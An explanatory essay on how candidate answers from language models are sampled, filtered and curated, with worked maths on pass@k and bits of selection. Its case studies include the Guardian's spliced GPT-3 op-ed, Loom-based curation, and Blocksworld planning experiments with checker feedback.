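# How answers are selected in language-model pipelines, and whether a selected answer shows reasoning

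## Where one answer is kept and the others are dropped

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A much simpler program, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Because each draw involves chance, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Developers and users exploit this by producing several answers and keeping one.

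Readers usually see only the answer that was kept. If someone cites it as evidence that the model can reason, what happened to the other answers matters. If a mathematician who knew the solution picked the answer from two hundred attempts, it is much weaker evidence about the model than the same answer from a single run. A *candidate* is one complete answer from a model, before any selection. The *final filter* is the last rule, program or person to choose which candidate is reported. AI Engineer's *Reasoning and Test-Time Compute*, a handbook chapter for software developers, treats producing a good candidate and returning it as separate accomplishments.

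### One question, nine points of choice

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short problems with automatic tests. One problem asks for a function that adds the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The largest Codex model solved this problem in 17% of attempts. There can be nine points of choice between a question like this and a published answer.

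| Point of choice | What survives | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Habits that led to preferred answers | Developers, raters, automatic tests |
| Problem and prompt | One question, in one wording, with or without hints | Experimenter or user |
| Token sampling | One next token | Sampler |
| Reasoning trace | One approach among those tried | Model, sometimes with a search program |
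| Parallel answers | As many candidates as the budget allows | Whoever sets the number |
| Automatic ranking | The candidate with the best score, or one that passes a check | Scorer, vote or checker |
| Reruns | The run that the user liked | User |
| Editing | Some passages, perhaps reworded | Editor |
| Publication | The results worth announcing | Author, company or newspaper |

Developers train models on answers that people preferred or that passed tests, so even a single draw reflects selection made before anyone asked the question. In a mild example, Chen and colleagues trained a copy of Codex further on correctly implemented functions only, and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. For GPT-2, a general text model, OpenAI also filtered the raw training text, using only web pages whose links had earned at least three points of approval on the discussion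 site Reddit (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

Then someone chooses a problem and words it. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because the public code they trained Codex on already contained solutions to many existing exercises. A prompt can also include a lot of help. In 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. According to the company, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had access to a curated corpus of good solutions, and its instructions included general tips on Olympiad problems. Someone reading the finished proofs would not guess that the model had this help.

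### Token sampling

For each possible next token $i$ the model outputs a score $u_i$. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T = 2$ they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen every time, which is known as greedy decoding.

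Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, added a cut-off called top-p or nucleus sampling. The sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With $p = 0.9$, the 10% token in the example is discarded and the other two rise to 67% and 33%. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Samplers apply temperature, top-k and top-p in that order, according to *DoubtLess* (2026). The recommended values for the reasoning mode of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) lists Google's defaults for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95.

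The cut-off removes tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have a fair chance of turning a text into nonsense. In a test by Holtzman and colleagues, a mid-sized GPT-2 continued an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable text as a whole, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

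A sampler's settings affect accuracy, even though the sampler has no information about whether an answer is correct. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a heavily compressed Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0% when the setting changed from greedy to a temperature of 0.6, while the share of runs stuck in loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the same change lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66.7% to 60.0%, but that is a difference of only four problems out of 60. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) holds questions and prompts fixed and varies only the sampler, across eight settings, to isolate such effects.

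Evaluators can also choose the temperature after seeing the results. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) reports each model's best result across all the temperatures tried as its final figure. This is the maximum of several noisy measurements, so it will tend to be somewhat too high.

### From the reasoning trace to the printed page

Codex wrote its function straight away, but current reasoning models first write an intermediate text called a reasoning trace. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so an early mistake carries forward. AI Engineer gives the example of (8+7)×3, where a model that writes 14 for the sum can multiply correctly and still get 42. A trace may also contain several approaches, of which the model abandons all but one. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026),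 model providers recommend temperatures of about 0.6 to 1 partly to encourage models to try several approaches. Temperatures this high also help to avoid loops. Counts of attempts rarely include the abandoned approaches.

Sometimes a harness manages the alternatives. A harness is the code that calls a model repeatedly and routes its outputs. AI Engineer describes Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 search program that has a model propose partial solutions, evaluates them and drops the unpromising ones. It solved four of twenty crosswords, and would have solved seven if it had returned the best state it explored for each puzzle, as judged in hindsight. The evaluator sometimes rejected valid words because they were unfamiliar.

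A harness can also request many whole answers in parallel, and *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that many high-performing model variants rely on sampling several candidates and then selecting among them. Each independent sample starts fresh, but sampling adds no knowledge, so even a hundred candidates can all contain the same misconception.

How much the extra candidates help depends on what information the filter uses. Chen and colleagues compared filters on the same model, the improved Codex. With one candidate per problem, it solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 candidates, keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and keeping one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. An autocomplete tool has no tests for the function its user is about to write, so only the two lower figures apply to it. Ranking candidates by total instead of average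 log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. Other pipelines use a vote among the final answers, or a second model trained to score them.

If users don't like the result, they run the model again. OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 took "a few tries" to produce a good sample, and that about half of its attempts on familiar topics succeeded. The sample OpenAI featured continued the same unicorn opening, this time fluently, and came from a larger version of the model with top-k sampling. OpenAI labelled it "machine-written, 10 tries".

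Users don't always see the completions that are dropped. *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, a blog post about writing with GPT-3, includes the setting "Best of: 18", which made the service generate eighteen completions and return one. The author published his settings, his full prompts and the model's outputs after the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that readers should be able to tell the author's contributions from the model's.

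*language ex machina* is an essay credited to an OpenAI model. The person who posted it discloses small edits and "curation on Loom", a tool for branching a text and following the preferred branch. Without a count of the branches, readers can't tell how much the curation contributed.

The last choice is which outputs to publish. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen its GPT-2 samples by hand and was engaging in "meta-cherry-picking", though it thought the samples were "not too unrepresentative". The disclosure is useful, but readers still have to rely on the company's judgement of what is representative.

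The same problem arose at the 2025 Math Olympiad. In an opinion article that year, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared sampling several solutions and submitting the best with a group of students who work separately and hand in only the strongest solution. She wrote that models "often" work this way, which doesn't show that the gold-medal systems did. But she also quoted the contest's president, who said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether humans were involved.

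Shortly before the contest, Joseph Myers (2025) proposed a rule on a discussion server for the proof-checking program Lean. An AI system may make many attempts, but it must decide which ones to submit; humans may not pick the best of 100. After the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao made the general point that the apparent capability of current AI tools can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance they get and how people report the results.

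### Pass@k, best-of-n and bits of selection

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, whether or not anything can pick it out. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ and the draws are independent,

$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model is right 5% of the time, the probability that 100 samples are all wrong is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so pass@100 is about 99.4%. A perfect filter, which finds a correct answer whenever one exists, would therefore report a correct answer about 99.4% of the time. A filter that picks at random would report one 5% of the time.

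*Best-of-n* means sampling $n$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and keeping the one that a scorer $s$ ranks highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; s(y_i).$$

When the filter picks from 100 candidates from the 5% model, its accuracy can be anything up to 99.4%, and can fall below 5% if the scorer favours wrong answers. The *generation-verification gap* is pass@$n$ minus the accuracy reached after selection. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, using 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Averaged over four test sets, the first candidate was right 68.4% of the time, and pass@100 was 91.9%. A majority vote reached 72.2%, while Weaver, their weighted combination of many scoring models, reached 87.7%, leaving a gap of 4.2 points.

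*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) describes pass@k as the standard for deployed code, mathematics and reasoning pipelines. This seems fair for code with a test suite, since the tests can find the working candidate. Elsewhere, pass@k overstates the pipeline's performance; Chen and colleagues interpret it as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests. The best sampling temperature also depends on the metric. For one small Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when a single success is enough.

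The 99.4% figure also holds only if the chance of success is 5% on every problem. A 5% average over a test set could also come from a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, and its pass@100 would still be 5%. Real results fall between these extremes. If all 164 problems had been equally hard for the improved Codex, its 37.7% success rate at one attempt would have meant almost 100% at a hundred, but the actual figure was 77.5%. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which the largest original Codex succeeds in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of single attempts. On the hardest, a hundred independent attempts would include a success only about 39% of the time.

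To estimate pass@k from data, they draw $n$ candidates per problem (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones and compute, then average over problems,

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all $k$-sized subsets that contain at least one correct candidate. With 5 correct out of 100 and $k = 10$ this gives 41.6%. Putting the observed 5% into the simple formula gives 40.1%, and that shortcut is on average too low.

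*Bits of selection* measure how much choosing took place. If someone kept one of $N$ equally available candidates, the number of bits is

$$B = \log_2 N.$$

Choosing one answer from N candidates can contribute at most log₂(N) bits. That limit is 3.3 bits for OpenAI's ten tries, 4.2 for the GPT-3 writer's eighteen completions, and 6.6 for one choice out of 100. The bits from successive stages add, so keeping one of ten runs of a best-of-18 service means selecting from 180 candidates, or 7.5 bits. The filter may contribute less than the limit, since a random pick from 100 also counts as 6.6 bits but does not make the answer more likely to be correct.

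How much a selection contributes depends on the size of the answer. A text of a hundred characters from a set of thirty symbols can take about $2^{490}$ forms, so a person who picks one working program out of 100 has not written it. The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question contains only two bits, so someone with the answer key could find the right option among random guesses. GPQA Diamond, one of the test sets that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, consists of such questions on graduate-level science. Llama's pass@100 on it was 81.0%, while a hundred blind guesses per question would have reached practically 100%. Blind guessing does better because the guesses vary, whereas the model can repeat the same wrong option. A high pass@100 on a test like this is therefore hardly evidence of scientific ability, and the 42.9% for the first candidate is more informative.

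### Four claims and three questions

Someone who says that an answer shows reasoning may be making any of four claims:

1. The model can sometimes produce the answer.
2. The model produces it reliably.
3. The answer depends on the steps that the model wrote down.
4. The model and the filter together reason.

The model that is right 5% of the time is unreliable on its own, but with a perfect filter the pipeline is very reliable. Whether the pipeline's success counts as reasoning depends on whether selecting is part of reasoning, which philosophers dispute. A high pass@1 would establish that the model is reliable on that kind of problem, but the written steps might still not contribute to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* concludes that, in one test, the model's answer was fixed before the trace ended. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the displayed argument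 is valid.

Which of these claims an answer supports depends largely on who or what made the final selection, what criterion was used, and whether the selector already had access to the correct answer.

For Codex's 77.5% result, the final filter kept answers that passed every test in a test suite. The tests contained the correct outputs for particular inputs, but not the program itself. The autocomplete tool's final filter ranks candidates by average log-probability, without access to the correct answer. Under Myers's proposal, the AI system would use its own judgement to choose among its attempts without having the solution, whereas a mathematician who picks the best of 100 attempts may well have it.

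Selection methods differ in how much they depend on knowing the correct answer. Weaver used correct labels for about 1% of the test questions, to estimate such things as how often candidates are right, and judged the rest without them. *Thinking to Recall* simulated a filter that kept, out of 100 samples per question, only those whose traces recalled facts, all of them true. Applying that filter requires knowing whether the intermediate facts are true, but not knowing the final answer. The simulation also left out questions for which a filter had no samples to keep, which cut one set from 1,000 questions to 975, so the questions were slightly selected too.

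The third question has no proper answer for the unicorn story. People at OpenAI chose the story because it read well, and there was no solution to check it against.

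## The Guardian's GPT-3 article of 2020: editors choose the passages

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came from GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. As with the unicorn story, people chose the text because they liked reading it, but here the editors chose individual passages from eight different essays.

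### From eight essays to one article

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, commissioned the piece after reading a bedtime story written by an AI (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*). She worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student who had already used GPT-3 to fool people by getting a fake blog post to the most-read spot on Hacker News.

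*How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans' study of the article's arguments, includes the full prompt. The prompt opens in the first person, with a speaker who says that it is an artificial intelligence, that many people think it is a threat, that Stephen Hawking has warned about it, and that it wants to convince the reader not to worry. The speaker adds, "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." The instructions that follow ask for an op-ed of around 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They also include an argument, that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. GPT-3 therefore started with a speaker, a thesis and one argument, and some of this supplied text is in the published article.

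Porr generated eight essays because GPT-3's quality varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. In a note under the article, the editors wrote that they had cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in some places. They also wrote that they could have run one of the essays whole, and that editing the piece took less time than editing many human op-eds. The published article was a little over 1,100 words, according to TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why*. If each essay had the requested 500 words, the editors used a bit more than a quarter of the 4,000 words generated.

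The Guardian then published a follow-up that described the eight outputs and printed one in full. According to Hinton and Wagemans, the problems included ignoring the word limit and producing random lists found on the internet. They thought the output printed in full clearly could not have passed for a normal opinion piece, and that the editors' claims in the note were "somewhat exaggerated". One of the other seven essays might still have been good enough to run whole, since the newspaper chose which one to print, but the only complete example doesn't support the editors' claim.

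### The critics and the newspaper's reply

Complaints started the same day. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) mainly objects that readers couldn't judge whether GPT-3 or the editors were more responsible for the result, because they had neither the original essays nor a list of the edits. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to cutting lines out of a few dozen spam e-mails and claiming that the spammers had composed Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called it "an absolute joke" and said it would have been interesting to see the eight essays.

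TechTalks quotes criticism of GPT-3 itself, rather than of the Guardian's editing, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often comes up in this dispute. In their experiments, GPT-3 continued a story as if grape juice were deadly, and proposed sawing off a door to get a table into a room. They concluded that it learns correlations between words and nothing about the world. If they are right, their objection also applies to an unedited essay. But TechTalks doesn't give the number of prompts they tried, and people can select failures as easily as successes.

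In her interview with Tobitt, Fontanella-Khan answered that the Guardian had followed its normal process, in which a writer sends a piece and the editors pull out the best and most interesting arguments. "It's what we do with human writers," she said. In her view, running a single essay would have missed the range of styles and arguments, and running all eight "would have seemed like just too much". She thought the published piece was representative of GPT-3's best outputs.

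This defence suits most op-eds better than it suits this one, which was meant as a demonstration. Fontanella-Khan said she wanted people to "get a sense of what it can do". Newspapers don't usually publish a human op-ed to show that its author can write one. Its readers want to learn about the subject, such as whether robots are dangerous, and removing a weak paragraph helps them.

The editing hides most of the evidence about whether GPT-3 can sustain an argument. To do that, a writer has to stay on the subject, avoid repeating or contradicting earlier paragraphs, and order the points so that they build on each other. OpenAI's researchers had reported, in a passage that Hinton and Wagemans quote, that GPT-3 sometimes repeats itself, contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages. Cutting removes repetitions and digressions, and reordering can supply a structure that none of the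 essays had. With eight essays available, the editors could also stop using each one at the point where it went wrong. The finished article is more than twice as long as the essay they had requested, so it looks like a longer sustained argument than GPT-3 was asked to write.

A human writer gets some of the same help, but she normally sends one draft, in an order she chose, and she can object to the changes. The writer at TechTalks had worked with many publications. They rejected articles they didn't want, but none had ever asked him for eight versions of one so that they could choose the best parts.

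Readers took the article's coherence as a property of GPT-3's writing. In an explainer, RMIT, an Australian university, suggests that people who read the whole article may be astonished at how "coherent and stylistically consistent" it is, and then asks whether software really wrote it all. Fontanella-Khan, however, had been trying to show how much the style varied.

Splicing can also make a model look worse. Hinton and Wagemans found an argument in nine of the article's seventeen paragraphs, and two of the passages contained counterarguments to the article's main claim. In another, GPT-3 wrote that humans should be careful about the evolution of AI. GPT-3 may have lost track of its thesis within a single essay, or the editors may have created the contradiction by combining passages from essays that were each consistent. The published text is compatible with both explanations.

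Hinton and Wagemans thought they could assess the arguments one at a time and still treat them as GPT-3's own, because the arguments stand in separate paragraphs. They tested five and accepted one. One rejected argument, that humans don't have to worry about fighting the AI because they have nothing to fear, is circular. Another is that robots need rights because "Robots are just like us", although the author is supposed to be a robot. The argument they accepted is that the AI is a servant of humans because it only does what humans program it to do. They expected even this argument to persuade few people, since humans have good reason to fear other humans.

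This is a sensible way to study a spliced text, but the editors also cut individual lines, so they may have removed a premise that appears to be missing. One in five isn't GPT-3's success rate, because Fontanella-Khan picked passages for interest rather than soundness, and Hinton and Wagemans left out repetitions and counterarguments when they chose their five. The case also isn't evidence of how well the models of 2026 construct a coherent argument.

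The article is evidence only that GPT-3 could sometimes produce publishable passages for a thesis that people had given it. An editor made the final selection, knowing which conclusion the piece was supposed to reach and what a good op-ed sounds like.

### How much choosing the editors could have done

If the editors had run one of the eight essays whole, their choice would have amounted to 3 bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of 8. Splicing passages from different essays allows far more. The number of separate choices they made isn't public, but if the article had ten passages and the editors chose each from eight versions, the limit would be 10 × 3 = 30 bits. The 30-bit figure is hypothetical, since the real essays didn't divide into ten matching passages.

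The difference matters a lot for quality. Suppose that each passage has an even chance of being good, independently of the others. Then an essay is good from beginning to end with probability $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%. With eight essays, the chance that at least one is good throughout is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-10})^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

An editor who can choose each passage separately only needs one good version of each, and the chance of that is

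$$(1 - 2^{-8})^{10} \approx 96\%.$$

The example assumes that passages from different essays fit together, but real passages may not. Still, it shows that a composite of the best parts can be much better than any single output, so it may not represent even the best ones.

The 30 bits do not include the order of the passages. Ten passages can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, which would add at most 21.8 bits if the editors were free to use any of them. In practice, many orders would make no sense, and others would be equally good.

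Rewriting is harder to count because an editor's new sentence wasn't among the candidates, so there is no number of candidates to take the logarithm of. One could instead use the probability that the model would have written the same thing. If GPT-3 gave the editor's word a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would take about a thousand draws on average to get that word, so inserting it is comparable to about 10 bits of selection. But this calculation requires the original text and the model's probabilities. In their note, the editors mentioned only cutting and reordering, and without the originals readers could not check whether anyone had also changed the wording.

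### Choosing while the model is still writing

The Guardian's editors chose passages after GPT-3 had finished writing, whereas a user of Loom, the branching tool used for *language ex machina*, chooses during the writing. GPT-3 generates several continuations of a text, the user picks one, and GPT-3 then generates several continuations of that. Each chosen continuation becomes part of the prompt for everything after it, so the user also influences which candidates GPT-3 generates later.

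*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the idea and their early tests of such an interface. They found that a user could get coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", without writing anything. Users tend to work this passively when text is easy to generate but difficult to change, and the developers wanted to discourage that. The tool's public code page, *loom*, by the programmer socketteer, lists commands for editing, merging and moving passages within the tree. A text made with Loom may therefore involve anything from pure selection to ordinary co-writing, and readers can't tell which from the finished page.

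By selecting among continuations, a user can get a story that GPT-3 would almost never write by itself. Suppose the user picks one of eight continuations at each of ten points. The limit is again 30 bits, but GPT-3 has written only 80 short passages. To do as much selecting among finished texts, the user would need $2^{30}$ of them, or more than a billion. Picking from eight samples makes any particular continuation at most eight times as likely to appear, so ten such choices make a particular text at most $2^{30}$ times as likely.

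Choosing among eight continuations contributes less than 3 bits when the continuations resemble each other. Reynolds and McDonell point out that at some places in a text the model gives a single token a probability of over 99%. Eight samples taken there will usually all begin with the same token. For this reason, their adaptive version of branching creates new branches mainly where the probability is spread over several tokens. At those places, a choice among eight contributes close to 3 bits.

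The person's contribution is clearest in long stories. GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the beginning of a novel was no longer in its input when it continued the end. Yet the five people who tested the interface reported that consistency over long stretches was surprisingly easy to maintain. Reynolds and McDonell attribute this partly to the current scene, which often implies what happened earlier, and partly to curation, since a user who remembers chapter one can drop every continuation that contradicts it. Consistency in a curated story therefore can't be credited to the model alone. These reports are weak evidence about how good the stories were, because there were only five testers and the developers themselves described the results.

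According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to the blog posts of the writer known as Janus, GPT-3 was producing respectable poems and paragraphs "with relatively small amounts of curation". Even with an exact count of the branches, readers wouldn't know what the curator was selecting for. The curator of *language ex machina* wrote that they had let in only text that made some kind of sense, and that they had something like a destination in mind. The essay met the curator's standard after many rounds of selection, but one reader quoted a paragraph from it and replied that the first sentence would do and "the remainder is fog".

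There is a more general attempt to measure what people contribute. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising a text is to the model. If the model would write the text $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the text contains $I(y) = -\log_2 p(y)$ bits of information. Given the human input $x$, such as a prompt or a draft, the text becomes less surprising, and $I(y \mid x)$ bits remain. The human contribution is the share that the input accounts for:

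$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}.$$

If a text contains 1,000 bits without the prompt and 700 bits with it, the human contribution is 30%. As expected, the measure is higher when a model polishes a person's finished text than when it works from a summary or only a title. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of examples, and their judgements agreed with the measure in about 96% of cases. The comparisons were relatively easy because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

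For the Guardian article, this formula would give people credit for the thesis and the self-driving cars in the prompt, but it has no term for the text that the editors threw away. One could add the bits of selection to the human side, but they would look small, since 30 bits is 3% of a 1,000-bit text. In the example with ten passages, those 30 bits are enough to raise the chance of an essay that is good throughout from 0.1% to 96%.

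## Planning puzzles: a person who knows the answer, or a program that checks it

Planning puzzles have correct solutions, whereas the Guardian's editors had no correct article to compare GPT-3's essays with. Someone who knows a puzzle's solution can lead a model to it without meaning to, a problem psychologists know from a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans and the helpful prompter

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse in Germany named Hans, who answered sums by tapping a hoof. A panel of 13 experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, but only 6% when von Osten didn't know it. In one test,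 von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account, in which Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right.

The questioners gave the answers away through small involuntary movements. To answer seven, Hans had to tap through the lower numbers first, so each tap was in effect a candidate answer. A questioner who knew the answer moved slightly at the seventh tap, and Hans stopped.

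Suppose someone who knows the right plan asks a language model for one, objects to each wrong plan, and stops when the right one appears. The person has picked the right plan from the model's guesses. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that credit and blame for the result fall "squarely on the human in the loop", even if that person didn't mean to steer the model. He first made the argument in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, where he directed it at "chain of thought prompting". The 2024 version drops that term, which usually means getting a model to write out its steps and doesn't require a person who knows the answer.

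Kambhampati asks whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again. A person who only says "try again" and stops at the tenth plan contributes at most 3.3 bits of selection. If they also point out that the red block is still in the way, they supply part of the plan, and counting the attempts doesn't measure that contribution.

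### Blocksworld with GPT-4

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested what the models could do without such help from people. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about coloured blocks on a table. The player can hold one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. In one example, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan takes yellow off orange, puts it down, picks up orange and stacks it on red. GPT-4 also took red off blue first, which was unnecessary but harmless, so its plan counted as correct.

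A program called VAL checked the plans. It goes through a plan one action at a time, checks that the rules allow the action in the current position, and updates the position. At the end it checks whether the goal holds. VAL needs the rules, the starting position and the goal, but not a known solution.

GPT-4 tried each of 600 problems with three to five blocks once, without help, after being given the rules and one worked example. Valmeekam and colleagues call this "one-shot" because of the one example. GPT-4 solved 206 problems (34.3%), and GPT-3 solved 6. Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 found a valid plan.

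The group then renamed the puzzle's actions and conditions, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "on the table" became "planet". This doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions and ignores what their names mean. But GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model was probably matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when the names change. This is reasonable evidence, but people might also do worse with the new names, and the 50 participants tried only the ordinary version.

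Next, the group took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed and had VAL reply to each wrong plan with its errors, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 now solved 41 of the 50, after 3.7 rounds on average. If those 50 were typical failures, GPT-4 and VAL together would solve about 88% of all the problems:

$$34.3\% + 0.82 \times 65.7\% \approx 88\%.$$

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) measured a score of 88% on 100 random problems. They also had GPT-4 check its own plans, and varied how much feedback it got from VAL.

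| Who judged the plans | Reply to a wrong plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | None, one attempt only | 40 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | Its own criticism | 55 of 100 |
| VAL | Only that the plan was wrong | 37 of 50 |
| VAL | The first error | 88 of 100 |
| VAL | All errors | 43 of 50 |

GPT-4 was a poor checker because it approved almost everything. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so about 41% of the plans it approved were wrong. Performance still rose from 40% to 55% with self-verification, although the extra attempts may account for the rise. Kambhampati cites this study as evidence that performance "actually worsens" with self-verification, but it was worse only in comparison with using VAL.

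Feedback from VAL raised the success rate from 40% to 74% even when it was only the word "wrong", with no hint about the mistake. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that detailed feedback makes little difference. I would not be confident either way, because with 50 problems per condition, the six more solved with detailed feedback could be chance or a useful improvement.

As with Codex, some problems were much harder for the model than others, so even 15 rounds didn't solve them all.

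Retries with a checker can also make a weak guesser seem capable on puzzles this small. In the example with the orange block, the shortest plan has two legal moves to choose from at the first step and three at each later step. A program that picked legal moves at random would find that plan once in 54 attempts on average. With 16 attempts and VAL to check them, it would succeed about a quarter of the time. GPT-4's plans were more useful than random ones, however. When the group gave them to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. On the disguised puzzle, starting from GPT-4's drafts took no fewer steps than starting from an empty plan.

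### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned the combination of model and checker into a general design called LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

1. A domain expert, with the model's help, writes down which actions exist, when the rules allow them and what they change. A user fills in the details of the particular problem.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
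3. A converter, which can also be a language model, translates the plan into the formats that the critics need.
4. Hard critics such as VAL check whether the plan is correct. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style.
5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise the critics reject it, and can name one error, list all the errors or suggest a repair.
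6. A controller combines the replies into a new prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

If the hard critics are sound, every plan they accept meets their specification, but the specification can be wrong. If the expert forgot that trucks need fuel, the critics will accept a plan that leaves a truck stranded.

The loop doesn't guarantee finding a plan, because the critics can only accept what the model proposes. On the disguised puzzle, GPT-4 solved 5 of the 50 problems in the feedback test, and VAL rejected every wrong plan on the other 45. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a travel-planning test on which the best earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. They report roughly a sixfold improvement with critics in the loop, which would be about 4%.

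People help set up the problem but don't take part in the repeated prompting, partly because it would take too much of their time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect. VAL has no solution to reveal, although its error messages do contain some information about the problem. Test suites can check programs in the same way, and proof checkers can check mathematical proofs. The design is wasteful for Blocksworld, since a classical planner solves such puzzles with far less computing. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend the design for problems that planners can't easily express.

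### Newer models and harder puzzles

The success rates for GPT-4 are now badly out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested newer models on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a collection by Valmeekam's group, including disguised Blocksworld. Without added planning components, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, with little variation between the sets. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% and was much less consistent.

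Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. They checked each plan with VAL afterwards and gave the model no feedback, so neither a checker nor a person could have steered it.

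| System | Ordinary names, solved of 360 | Random names, solved of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core, while the language models used far more computing power. Results also differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Blocksworld problems to Scorpion Maidu's 29, but it solved only 16 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, where the planner solved 31.

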